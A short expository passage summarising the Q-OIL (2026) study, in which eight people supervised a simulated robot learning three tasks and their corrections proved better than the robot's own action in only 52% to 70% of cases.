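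Labelling who took an action doesn't show whether the action was good. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot while it learned three tasks, and intervened when they thought it was failing or making too little progress. Measured against a well-trained reference policy, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, so a robot that copied every correction would often have replaced its own action with one that was no better.
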